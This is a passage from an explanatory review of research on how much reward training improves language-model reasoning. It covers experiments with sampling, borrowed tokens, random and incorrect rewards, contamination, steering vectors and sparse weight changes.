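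The sampler may also have failed to reach its target, the power distribution. On AIME, it nearly doubled both the share of responses with no final answer, from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain that the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few points of high uncertainty. The original method picks its rewriting points evenly along the answer, so most rewrites are wasted. However, when Zhang, Lu and colleagues restricted the rewriting to points where they expected reward training to matter most, the results did not improve. The experiment shows that this sampler can't replace reward training on long problems, but a better one might do more.

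In chess, too, uniform sharpening explained only part of what reward training had changed.

### One word and a few borrowed choices

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* also tried much smaller interventions on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, using 120 AIME problems. The reward-trained version nearly always began with "Alright", so the researchers made the base model begin with this word too. In another test, both models predicted each next token of the answer. Where their most likely tokens differed, the researchers used the trained model's choice, and everywhere else they sampled from the base model.

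| Method | 1 attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, beginning with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choices where they differ | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Reward-trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The opening word recovered about a third of the gain with one attempt. A single word can't teach a model mathematics, so this is good evidence that part of the improvement was already available to the base model. The 3.2-point gain is also larger than the variation in the base model's score between runs, which was about two points.

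Borrowing the reward-trained model's choices for only 4% of the tokens recovered about 90% of the gain, which shows how few decisions separate the two models. This method still requires reward training, because the reward-trained model has to make those choices.

The share of tokens that change does not measure how rare a solution was, because even a small share of choices can be hard to hit by chance. In answers of about 6,200 tokens, 4% is roughly 250 choices. If the base model made each of them 30% of the time, it would make all 250 about once in 10¹³¹ attempts. A correct answer needs far fewer of them, since most of the replacements in a sample of successful answers only changed the wording.

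The rest of the gain seems to depend on when the model writes "Wait". The trained model wrote it almost six times per answer, often before checking its work, but inserting it by a fixed rule cut the base model's score by more than half. A "Wait" at the wrong moment can interrupt reasoning that was going well.

With 256 attempts per problem, the base model and the reward-trained model both solved about 61% of the problems, and the base model with borrowed choices solved 67.5%. That lead is probably not due to chance when compared with the reward-trained model, but it could be when compared with the base model alone. Apparently, a model can use the helpful decisions learned through reward training while avoiding at least some of the narrowing that came with them.

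### Random and wrong rewards

Researchers can also keep the training but remove the information from the reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards in one run and with rewards for incorrect answers in another. Neither reward could teach the model which solutions were right, yet both produced most of the MATH-500 gain that correct rewards did.

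Changes to the prompt worked too. The same researchers found an irrelevant piece of text that raised the score, as they report in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) put a single worked example in the prompt. Together with Karan and Du's results for the same model, these give the following gains on MATH-500:

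| Change to Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant text in the prompt | 19.4 |
| Low temperature | 19.4 |
| Training on random rewards | 21.4 |
| Training on rewards for incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| One worked example in the prompt | 24.4 |
| Sampling from the power distribution | 25.2 |
| Training on correct rewards | 29.1 |

The studies used different prompts and settings, so small differences in the table mean little. But a model that gains about 20 points from irrelevant text was performing far below its ability. The worked-example study found that up to about 20% of this model's MATH-500 answers got stuck in repetition, which training or a better prompt can fix. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that many papers on reward training underestimated their base models, and that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat putting a few examples in the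 prompt. Here, training with correct rewards beats the examples by about five points, but training with random rewards does not beat them.

Random rewards push every behaviour up as often as down, yet they still change the model. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops an update from reinforcing a change once a token's probability has moved too far. Suppose the limit is 20% of the token's current probability in either direction. A token with a probability of 90% can fall to the lower limit of 72% but cannot reach the upper limit of 108%. For such a token, clipping blocks some of the downward pushes and none of the upward ones, so it sharpens the model by tending to make likely tokens more likely.

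Sharpening makes a model use its most likely approach more often, which raises the score if that approach is good but can otherwise do nothing or make the model worse. Shao and colleagues report that rewards of this kind often fail on Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that they helped a Llama model on only two of the tasks tested.

Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gain to data contamination, meaning that these problems were in the text the model was first trained on. Random rewards would then help the model recall the answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces such recall to particular layers of the network. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so it largely assumes the contamination that an independent test would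 have to show.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that random rewards can help even without contamination. They confirm that clipping makes the model's output less varied, but find that reducing variety is not enough to improve the score. The two explanations can both be true, since a memorised answer is also one the model is likely to give.

Models can also reach similar scores after changing in different ways. *Mirage or Method?* counted how often Qwen2.5-7B used program code in its reasoning. On one task, correct rewards cut the figure from 89.1 to 12.4, while random rewards raised it slightly, to 94.2. So even where random rewards produce most of the gain in accuracy, they may not change the model's reasoning in the same way as correct rewards.

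### Steering the network's internal activity

A more direct intervention changes the network's internal activations while it writes. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) found that some habits of reasoning models correspond to directions in these activations. Adding the direction for backtracking, for example, made models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 go back over their work more often.

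*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to separate reasoning behaviours from the timing of their use. The base model supplies the behaviours, each of which a steering vector can switch on, and a classifier taken from a reasoning model determines when to switch on each one. The base model generates every token, and its weights stay the same. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that if this hybrid performs nearly as well as the reasoning model, training mainly taught the reasoning model when to use behaviours that the base model already had.

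The way they made the vectors weakens this conclusion. They ran the reasoning model's answers through the base model, found the places where the two would have chosen different tokens, and trained the vectors to make the base model choose the reasoning model's tokens there. The vectors and the classifier therefore both carry information from the reasoning model. A vector has far fewer parameters than the network, so it is unlikely to contain a whole method for solving problems, but it could combine existing features in a way that the base model never did by itself.

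Inserting "Wait" by rule failed in Zhang, Lu and colleagues' experiment, as would be expected if timing is what matters. They propose a stricter test that would take only reflective words from the trained model, at the points where that model produces them, and compare the result with a rule that inserts such words equally often. Nearly three-quarters of the replacements they examined in successful answers were ordinary changes of wording, so reward training may improve more than the timing of pauses and checks.

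### Small changes to the weights

Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared models' parameters, or weights, before and after reward training. The training could update every weight but changed only a small part of the network. This might suggest that reward training makes only minor adjustments to what a model can do.

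If training changed 5% of the weights in a model with seven billion, it changed 350 million weights, seven times as many as each of the chess models that learned to outplay their demonstrators has in total. Some of the other weights may have stayed the same only because of rounding. Models often store weights to two or three significant digits during training, which can erase very small updates.

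A small change in a model's weights can have a large effect on its behaviour. If a model gives two possible next steps scores of 5.1 and 5.0, raising the second score by 0.2 changes which step ranks higher. Small changes at each step also compound over a long task, so a little forgetting or a little improvement can determine whether an agent completes it.
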